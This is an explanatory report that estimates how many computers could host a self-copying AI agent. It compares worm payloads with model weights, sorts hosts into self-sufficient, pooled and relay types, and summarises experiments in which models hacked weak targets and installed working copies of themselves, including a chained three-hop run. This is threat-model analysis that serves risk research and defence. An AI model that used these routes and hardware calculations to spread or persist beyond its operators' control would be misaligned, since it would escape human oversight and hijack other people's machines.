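# Which hijacked or rented machines could host a capable AI agent

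## What malware and an AI agent each need from a machine

Malware is software that runs on a computer against its owner's wishes. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another, and a bot is malware that puts a machine under someone else's remote control. Both are usually small programs, and almost any device with an internet connection has enough memory to run them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and picks the next. An agent that runs its model on the same machine needs gigabytes of memory and a processor fast enough to make the model useful. Many computers lack one or the other, so such an agent could run on far fewer machines than ordinary malware can. The number of suitable machines affects how far an agent could spread over hijacked or rented computers and how hard it would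 be to remove.

### Payload sizes

A program's payload is everything that has to reach a machine before the program can run there. The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 had a payload of 376 bytes, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text. With its delivery headers, it made up a single network packet of 404 bytes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The paper gives the sizes of two earlier worms as about 4 kilobytes for Code Red and about 60 kilobytes for Nimda.

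Mirai turned home routers, internet cameras and video recorders into bots in 2016. The security company Trend Micro lists a sample from that December at 77 kilobytes in its threat catalogue (*ELF_MIRAI.E*). Later versions have stayed small. Point Wild (2025), another security firm, analyzed a variant from June 2025 that was 147 kilobytes.

Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows machines from late 2008, came in several versions. Trend Micro measured one at 160 kilobytes, and Cabel's *WORM_DOWNAD.AE* lists a later one at 73 kilobytes. A program can take up more space when it runs than its file size suggests. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran had to remove two layers of packing before they could read the worm's code. Even unpacked, Conficker was no burden on a PC.

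WannaCry, the ransomware that locked files around the world in May 2017, was very large by these standards, at 3.7 megabytes. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Malware Initial Findings Report* (2017) found that the component that encrypts the victim's files made up 3.5 megabytes of this. That component also contains messages to the victim in 28 languages and software for paying the ransom over the anonymity network Tor.

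A language model is much larger. It consists of numbers set by training, called parameters, which are stored in a file known as the model's weights. A mid-sized model has 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 13.5 gigabytes (GB).

| Payload | Size in bytes | Copies that would fit in 13.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer (2003) | 376 | 36 million |
| Mirai (2016 sample) | 76,952 | 175,000 |
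| Conficker (2008 sample) | 160,480 | 84,000 |
| WannaCry (2017) | 3,723,264 | 3,600 |
| Weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13,500,000,000 | 1 |

Machines of the time had more than enough memory for the malware. Microsoft's stated minimum for Windows XP, one of the systems Conficker infected, was 64 MB, about 400 times the size of the Conficker file but only about 1/200 of what the model's weights need. A present-day PC with 8 GB of memory could easily run any of the four old programs but could not hold the model in memory.

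Memory therefore placed almost no limit on where the old programs could spread. Slammer could infect only computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server, or its desktop edition, with a particular flaw unpatched. It reached more than 90 percent of them within ten minutes, and Moore and colleagues put the total infected at 75,000 or more. Conficker at first depended on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared. To estimate how far such a worm might spread, an analyst had to count the machines with the flaw. For an agent that carries its own model, the analyst also has to work out which of those machines could run it, which depends on hardware that the owners bought for other purposes.

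### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts that take up space: the weights, the inference software, the harness and the context memory.

The weights are nearly always the largest part of an AI agent. During inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, the model reads and writes text in tokens, usually short words or parts of words. It normally writes them one at a time, and each new token requires another round of calculations with the weights, so the weights have to be in memory that the processor can read quickly. A disk can store them, but reading them from disk for every token would make inference extremely slow on most machines.

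Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, at which the 27-billion-parameter model would take up 54 GB. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. The 13.5 GB figure already assumes quantisation. A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation by using only some of its parameters, the active ones, for each token. The selection changes from token to token, however, so the machine normally still has to hold the full set in memory.

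Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The companies behind the strongest models generally keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that frontier models, the most capable of their day, need too much computing hardware for self-contained malware to carry them. Their experimental worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once.

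Inference software loads the model's weights and does the arithmetic. Its size ranges from a few megabytes to several gigabytes, depending mostly on how many of the chip maker's libraries come with it.

The harness is the ordinary software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act in a loop. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) explains that the model does the inference and planning, while the harness supplies the prompts, tools, credentials, stored notes and access to files and networks. The harness is mostly text and program code and is much smaller than the weights, but the agent can do nothing without it. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone by itself, whatever its weights encode.

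Context memory, also called the KV cache, is the working memory a model needs for the text it is handling. It grows with the length of that text and can reach gigabytes on a long task. The machine creates it during the run, so it doesn't add to the payload, but it must share space with the weights. Many descriptions of agents use "memory" differently, usually to mean text notes that the harness saves between steps, which take up very little space.

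Where all this is stored depends on the machine. In most PCs, main memory serves the central processor. Some also have a graphics card with its own memory, called VRAM, which is faster and usually smaller. Apple-silicon Macs have unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share. A PC with 32 GB of main memory and 8 GB of VRAM can hold the 13.5 GB model in main memory but not on its graphics card, so it will run the model more slowly than if the model fit in VRAM.

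An agent can have a small payload and still need a powerful machine. In *Import AI 432*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that used a small language model on the victim's own computer to look for a badly configured Windows service. Some recent Windows PCs come with a model already installed, so such malware could leave the weights out of its payload. The computer would still need enough memory and a suitable chip to run the model. In late 2025, these requirements restricted the technique to high-end workstations and Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows models with dedicated AI hardware.

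### Self-sufficient, pooled and relay hosts

A machine can serve an agent in three ways, and estimates that mix them up can differ enormously even when the arithmetic is correct.

A self-sufficient host can hold and run the agent's model by itself, so the agent could keep working even if every other machine dropped off the network. This is the most demanding role, and most small devices have too little memory for it.

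A pooled host holds part of a model and runs it jointly with other machines. Clark reports that Exo Labs, which makes software for running AI on one's own hardware, linked an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, to an Apple Mac Studio. The Spark processed the prompt because it had about four times the computing power, and the Mac generated the answer because it could move data in and out of memory about three times as fast. On a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the pair worked 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. Either machine could run that model by itself, so pooling only made it faster. Pooling adds new hosts to the count only when the machines share a model that none of them could hold alone, and how well that works depends heavily on the connections between them.

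A relay host runs only the harness and gets its inference from elsewhere, so it needs little computing power. Guan and colleagues built a worm and released it only inside a sealed test network. It put a copy of its model on any machine it took over that had a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, down to small connected devices, sent their queries to those GPU machines. A relay could also query a commercial AI service, but the company that runs the service could notice and close the account.

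The number of machines that could host an AI agent has at least three answers, depending on the type of host. For relay hosts, it may approach the number of machines that ordinary malware can reach. For self-sufficient hosts it is much lower, and for pooled hosts it depends on assumptions about networks as much as about memory. The relay figure is the easiest to misread, because adding relays doesn't add computing power to run the model. If a thousand relays depend on one GPU machine, the agent can act from a thousand places, but all of them stall if a defender finds that machine. Guan and colleagues avoided this weakness by spreading copies of the model over several hosts, but that approach depends on how many self-sufficient hosts there are.

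### Agents that act alone and worms that people release

People worry that an AI agent will obtain machines and copy itself to them without anyone having told it to, and also that people will build a worm with a model inside and release it on purpose. The experiment by Guan and colleagues belongs with the second worry, because researchers wrote the harness, chose the model and started the first copy. The two events call for different safeguards and raise different questions of blame, but the model's hardware requirements are the same. In either case, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and a given graphics card runs it at the same speed.

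A worm's designer can choose an open-weight model to suit the machines within reach. An agent trying to preserve itself, rather than hand its task to a smaller model, would have to move its own weights. If it ran on one of the largest models, it would first have to get those weights off the developer's servers, and few machines elsewhere could host them. An estimate for one case therefore applies to the other only if both assume a model of the same size.

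### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of the number of machines goes through six steps.

1. Set the bar. The analyst decides what the agent has to be able to do, which fixes the smallest model that will serve. Everything after this depends on that choice.
2. Test fit. The weights, the inference software and the context memory have to fit together in the memory a machine has free, after the operating system and the owner's own programs have taken their share.
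3. Test speed. A machine may hold the model and still produce tokens too slowly for the agent to finish anything useful.
4. Count. The figure to look for is the installed base, meaning the machines of a kind in use now. Annual sales are easier to find, but they leave out older machines that still work.
5. Discount. Some machines that pass both tests are out of reach, spend most of the day switched off, or have owners who would soon notice the load. What remains is the host pool, the machines an agent could in practice obtain, run on and keep.
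6. Add up. The analyst sums the classes of machine, counts each machine once and keeps self-sufficient, pooled and relay hosts in separate columns.

Counts of infected machines can be badly wrong even for ordinary malware. By late January 2009, Porras and colleagues had logged 4.7 million internet addresses with version A of Conficker and 6.7 million with version B. Internet providers often give the same computer a new address, so one infected PC could be counted several times, and some owners had since cleaned their machines. The researchers put the number of active infections at about 1 million for version A and under 3 million for version B. The address totals were therefore nearly five times the estimated number of active infections for version A and more than twice the number for version B.

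## Deciding how capable the agent must be

The first step in estimating how many machines could host a capable agent is to define "capable", and that choice can change the result more than any hardware count. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB and a model with 700 billion takes up about 350 GB. Many home computers have room for the smaller model, but hardly any have room for the larger one. Two analysts who agree on every figure for PCs and servers can therefore still reach very different totals if they define "capable" differently.

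### Three bars

The lowest bar is an agent that can use tools to complete simple tasks, as Dreadnode's prototype did when it searched for a misconfigured Windows service.

The middle bar requires the agent to copy itself to a weakly defended machine. It has to gain access, move several gigabytes of weights, install inference software, start the model and check that it answers. A mistake at any step leaves no working copy.

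The strictest standard is that the agent must sustain itself for weeks without human help. Owners switch machines off, delete software they don't recognize and close accounts, so the agent has to find new machines, or the money to rent them, at least as fast as it loses old ones.

The right bar depends on how much help people give. An agent acting alone has to clear the highest one. But someone who releases a worm can choose the targets, pay for servers and repair whatever breaks. They can also write ordinary code to do the copying, as in older worms, and leave the model only the steps that call for judgment. Such a worm might need a model that clears only the lowest bar.

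### Replication tests in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers parts of both upper bars. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence (keeping access to machines and staying out of human control). The institute tested seven frontier models on 65 tasks in 20 groups, using a closed environment and simulating outside services where possible.

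In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would meet it. The models were good at renting servers through a provider's website and at sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies require, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get weights past realistic security. Most of these weaknesses concern the highest bar. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself. The institute tested each ability separately, so even a model that passes them all might fail to put the steps together.

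Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built 32 AI systems on open-weight models and gave each one ten tries at starting a separate, working copy of itself on another device. The devices were containers, which are isolated environments that share a physical server, and the systems were allowed to use them from the start. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 10 percent at that size to 70 percent at 123 billion parameters.

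Model size was only a rough guide to success, however. Pan and colleagues saw replication only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. They also tried target machines with incomplete software, a restricted network connection or too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded. Lacking the right software is therefore not enough reason to exclude a machine from an estimate. A shortage of memory is much harder for an agent to work around.

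### Palisade Research's experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a machine and then copy itself there, which neither of the studies above did. The researchers, at the AI safety organization Palisade Research, carried out more than 1,000 runs. A typical run involved one machine with the agent on it and one target with a deliberately flawed website. The agent received a single prompt instructing it to get into the target and install a working copy of the model and harness. The websites had four kinds of flaw, in how they checked logins, built pages from templates, queried a database and controlled who could see what. All four are common in real software. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

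The open-weight models all came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and their names include their parameter counts. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The table shows the results against the first target website.

| Model | GPUs running the model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
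|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One 80 GB A100 | 59 | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One 80 GB A100 | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One 80 GB A100 | 26 | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two 80 GB H100s | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reached over the internet | 40 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%), all copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This raises the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused 77 times, from 7 to 19 percent. Leaving out refusals is reasonable for an estimate of capacity, because people who have a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

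Claude Opus 4.6 did best by far, but it installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on the target instead of itself, because Anthropic keeps the weights of Opus on its own servers. Any copy would be only as capable as that Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the same job, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs without a refusal.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have the same number of parameters, so their weights need the same amount of memory. The older model took control of the target in 36 percent of runs and never finished a copy. The newer one took control in 81 percent and finished four copies. A new release can therefore complete a task that an older model of the same size could not, on the same machines.

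Qwen3.6-27B also outscored a model more than four times its size, though the samples are too small to show that it is better at the task. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 22 to 47 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and about 10 to 33 percent for the larger model, which is from an earlier generation and used a different harness. Still, the results do not suggest that an agent needs more than about 30 billion parameters to copy itself to a weak target.

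For most of the models, breaking in was easier than installing the copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of these it failed to start the second agent that was supposed to install the copy. Later failures usually came from file transfers that timed out and tasks that outgrew the model's context. A better harness might fix both problems, so these models could probably do better than their results in the table.

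Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They set up four machines at cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB GPU, and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on the first. Each of the three target machines had a different kind of flaw. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself and started the new copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third machine then took over the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

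One completed chain proves that the process can repeat, but it gives little idea of how often it would. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If each copy had only one try, the chance of completing all three steps would be about 1 in 1,000. An agent that could keep trying unnoticed would have much better odds.

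### How far the results carry over

The targets were easy to break into. Each website had one simple flaw, and none had the firewalls, limits on repeated attempts or intrusion detection that protect many real systems. Each also stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to search for one. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because an agent would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU.

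Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agent had carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it "more a worm with a planner attached". According to the article, the researchers told the models to replicate, and moving so much data across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Watkins added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

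The models were following instructions, but that doesn't affect the count of machines. The weak targets and conspicuous transfers do affect it, and they belong in the discount at step 5 of the estimate. Air and colleagues reply that people who run AI servers transfer large models all the time. If so, the transfers would stand out much more in an ordinary office than in a data center. Watkins's remark about Mythos concerns how capable the agent must be, since it applies only if the agent has to match the strongest models.

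Air and colleagues also suggest that their result could be achieved on consumer hardware, but they didn't test this. They ran every open-weight model on data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card in 2025, has 32 GB. Their suggestion relies on *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), in which the research organization Epoch AI calculated that the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion parameters. Both of the successful smaller Qwen models are below that limit.

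Epoch AI's calculation assumes 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens. Air and colleagues report that the 122-billion-parameter model's files take up about 119 GB, or roughly 8 bits per parameter, so at least that model ran with less quantisation than Epoch AI assumed. A context of 8,000 tokens is also short for an agent. Air and colleagues split the work between two agents because a single one tended to run out of context, and some runs still failed for that reason. Qwen3.6-27B may well be able to copy itself from one gaming PC to another, but its 33 percent success rate was measured on much larger graphics cards.

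### What models under 30 billion parameters can do

An agent can do harm without copying itself. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, examines what people could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri broke past cases of online disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into pieces of text, sound and images, and estimated how much computing a small model would need to produce them. Puri compared the totals with what two chips, Nvidia's V100 and Apple's M2 Ultra, could supply. One chip would be enough for much of the estimated range in every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

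The study assumes that such small models are good enough for the job, which Puri concedes is not yet fully proven. The campaigns also consist of producing content, which is less demanding than operating an unfamiliar computer. The findings are therefore evidence only about the lowest of the three bars.

Puri also measured how quickly small models were improving, using a public leaderboard's scores for more than 5,000 open models. The size a model needed to average 35 percent across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best model averaged 52 percent. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the tenfold fall mostly describes 2024. This evidence is too thin to forecast when a much smaller model will match Qwen3.6-27B, partly because, as Puri points out, developers can tune models to do well on well-known tests. If the same pace continued,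 a model with 2.7 billion parameters would match it by about spring 2027.

### How fast the bar moves

The most capable models have improved quickly at replication. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. The number of possible hosts depends on how soon smaller models that anyone can download catch up.

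Epoch AI measured this delay in August 2025 by comparing the best open models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. On average, the small models were 6.3 months behind on a combined index of several tests, a little over 7 months behind on two sets of difficult exam-style questions, and 12.4 months behind in a ranking based on which answers users prefer. Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. These measures also mostly test how well models answer questions, while an agent may have to operate a computer for hours.

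If the same lag still applied, models that fit on a gaming card would match Opus 4.6 sometime between August 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because the measurement is more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, contains no newer measurement.

More recent comparisons cover the strongest open-weight models of any size. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available proprietary models. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. In May 2026, Epoch AI had put the average gap since January at four months.

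These lags are shorter than the one for gaming cards, but the models are far larger. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights would take about 550 GB at 4 bits each. An analyst who read that open models were three months behind and then counted gaming PCs would be combining a large model's ability with a small model's hardware needs.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar machine.

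Computer intrusion is closer to what a self-copying agent would have to do. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that each tested a specific skill, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

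If open models fall further behind on long tasks, that matters most for the highest bar. GLM-5.2 came out the month after Air and colleagues published their experiment, so their results don't include an open-weight model of its strength. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

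### Four size classes

The table divides the models an analyst is likely to consider into four size classes. The memory figures are for the weights alone, and the last column is a judgment based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Size class | Weights at 4 bits | Example | Highest bar the class can plausibly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 billion parameters | 4.5 GB | DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | Simple tool tasks |
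| About 30 billion | 15 GB | Qwen3.6-27B | Copying itself to a weakly defended machine |
| About 120 billion | 60 GB | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Copying itself to a weakly defended machine |
| 700 billion or more | 350 GB or more | GLM-5.2, Amazon Ergo | Possibly sustaining itself for weeks, though no one has shown this |

Models with around 9 billion parameters have become much better at answering questions. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from May 2025 scored 61 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, almost twice GPT-4's score two years earlier. That score doesn't show that the model could replicate itself. In tests by Pan and colleagues, no model under 14 billion parameters copied itself, even with access to the target. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones of the same size may do better.

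The 30-billion-parameter class, which includes models such as the 27- and 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, is the smallest with direct evidence of meeting the middle bar. It is therefore the natural starting point for estimating how far a self-copying agent could spread.

The evidence for the 120-billion-parameter class is less clear. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself less often than Qwen3.6-27B, but it is also an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Larger models usually do better than smaller ones of the same generation, so an analyst who expects stronger defenses or longer tasks than those in Palisade's experiment has reason to use this class.

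The strongest open-weight models have 700 billion parameters or more, so that size class is the best candidate for the highest bar, an agent that survives for weeks. There is little evidence that a model of any size can meet that bar. The chain of copies in Palisade's experiment ran for less than three hours against undefended targets, and RepliBench tested the parts of persistence separately. An analyst who uses this class for such an agent is assuming that its models can meet the bar.

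## Working out whether a model fits in memory

An analyst can calculate the size of a model's weights and context memory from figures the developer publishes with the model. A machine's free memory is harder to know because it depends on what else the machine is running.

### Weights

The size of the weights depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

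At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 54 GB. They take up 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, so its weights take up 1,488 GB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits.

Real 4-bit files are usually larger than the formula suggests, because developers leave some parts of the model at higher precision. For example, ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w4a16* (2026), a 4-bit version of a 9-billion-parameter model, keeps the image-reading part, the table of token codes and many of the attention layers at 16 bits. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that 4-bit versions of four coding models were about 3.4 times smaller than the originals, instead of the expected 4. At that ratio, or about 4.7 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would take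 up nearly 16 GB.

The difference can be much greater at very low precision. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, offers a nominal 1-bit file of one recent model that is 72.5 GB, well over a third the size of the 188 GB 8-bit file. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* explains that part of this model has to stay at 4 bits or more to avoid damage. Where a quantised file exists, its size is a better guide than the formula.

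### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert is always active, as the diagram in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, but the machine has to store them all. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 17.5 GB, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.6* lists 22 GB of memory as enough to run the model.

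A common error is to use active parameters instead of total parameters in the formula for weights. GLM-5.2's 40 billion active parameters would take up 20 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on a 24 GB gaming card, but the full weights take up more than 18 times as much memory as the active parameters.

### Context memory

For every token it reads or writes, a model saves two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it can refer back to the token later without repeating the calculation. These numbers make up the context memory:

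context memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is for keys and values. Key-value heads are parallel parts of a layer that each save their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers are in each key or value. Inference software normally uses 2 bytes per number.

Some layers don't need more memory as the text gets longer. Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.6-27B, but 48 of them use a newer design, linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. These summaries take up only about 0.15 GB in total. The other 16 layers save keys and values for every token, with 4 key-value heads of size 256. The context memory is therefore 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, or 0.5 GB for 8,000 tokens and 6.6 GB for 100,000. Counting all 64 layers would wrongly give 26 GB for 100,000 tokens.

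Larger models do not always need more context memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B, but it needs only 2.5 GB for 100,000 tokens. Of its 48 layers, 12 save keys and values, according to immers.cloud's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*. The model directory ApX lists it with 2 key-value heads, half as many as Qwen3.6-27B.

GLM-5.2 needs a different calculation because it compresses each token's keys and values into a single set of 576 numbers per layer. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers for it, so at 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 78 × 576 × 2 = 89,856 bytes. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 9 GB, plus a small index that helps the model find relevant passages. Storing full keys and values for all 64 attention heads would take up about 511 GB.

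The table gives the results for one model in each size class. The figures for the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, come from Qwen's published configuration, in which 8 of 32 layers save keys and values.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Context memory for 8,000 tokens | Context memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 0.3 GB | 3.3 GB |
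| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 0.7 GB | 9.0 GB |

A short chat fits easily into 8,000 tokens. An agent needs far more because the harness adds the output of each command and the contents of each file to the model's context. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, an agent makes about 150 tool calls per task on average and works for about 50 minutes, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. A context of that length would take up 6 GB on Qwen3.6-27B, nearly half as much as the 4-bit weights. Leaving context out of a memory estimate is therefore a serious error for agents, though it hardly matters for chat.

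Storing each number in 1 byte instead of 2 halves context memory, and vLLM's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a guide from the makers of a popular inference program, recommends this setting on some AMD chips. A harness can also reduce context memory by summarizing old text or handing part of the job to a second agent with an empty context, as Palisade's did. Two agents running on one machine at the same time can share the weights, but each needs its own context memory.

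### Which models fit

Treating all installed memory as free is another common error. Windows, a browser and a few background programs can easily occupy 4 to 8 GB of a PC's main memory, which leaves 8 to 12 GB on a 16 GB laptop. That is roughly enough for Qwen3.5-9B, which needs 7.8 GB at 4 bits with a long context, but not for Qwen3.6-27B. An analyst who assumed the full 16 GB was free would conclude that the larger model fits, with 2.5 GB left for context. An agent could free some memory by closing the owner's programs, but the owner would probably notice.

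The next table reserves 10 percent of the memory, or 2 GB if that is more, for everything except the weights and context. This is reasonable for a graphics card or a server that does little else, but too little for the main memory of a PC in everyday use. Unsloth allows slightly more in its guide to *Qwen3.8*, a very large model, recommending at least 450 GB of memory for a 397 GB file. In the table, "long" means that the model fits with 100,000 tokens of context, and "short" means that it fits with 8,000 tokens but not 100,000.

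| Model and precision | 8 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4 bits | Short | Long | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 bits | No | Long | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 16 bits | No | No | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits | No | No | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8 bits | No | No | No | Short | Long | Long |
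| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | No | No | No | No | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 4 bits | No | No | No | No | Long | Long |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 8 or 16 bits | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, 4, 8 or 16 bits | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The most important result for the middle bar, an agent that can copy itself to a weakly defended machine, is that Qwen3.6-27B needs a 24 GB card at 4 bits. By the formula, the model and 100,000 tokens of context only just fit, taking up 20.1 GB of the 21.6 GB available. With a more realistic file size of nearly 16 GB, there would be room for just under 90,000 tokens. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* recommends a total of 17 to 19 GB for a newer model of the same size at 4 bits, which is also too much for a 16 GB card.

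According to both the table and the vLLM guide, a single 80 GB GPU can hold Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 4 bits. For 8 bits, the guide recommends at least four 80 GB GPUs or two 141 GB H200s, but Palisade ran the 8-bit version on two 80 GB GPUs. Hardware recommendations often allow for the longest possible context or for many users, so an analyst who treats them as minimums will undercount the machines that can host the model.

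GLM-5.2 needs about 381 GB at 4 bits with a long context, so with the 10 percent allowance the machine must have at least 423 GB. Six 80 GB GPUs in one server would be enough. Latent Space's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a news roundup, mentions a user who ran the model on two M3 Ultra Mac Studios as a pooled host.

### What quantisation costs on long tasks

Going from 16 to 4 bits reduces the memory that Qwen3.6-27B needs from 80 GB to 24 GB, so it can run on a gaming card instead of a datacenter GPU. This helps an agent only if the quantised model can still do the job. Short tests are encouraging. Unsloth's *Qwen3-Coder* cites a coding test in which a 480-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 percent at 4 bits and 61.8 percent at 16. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, so a small rise in the error rate could matter more than in a short test.

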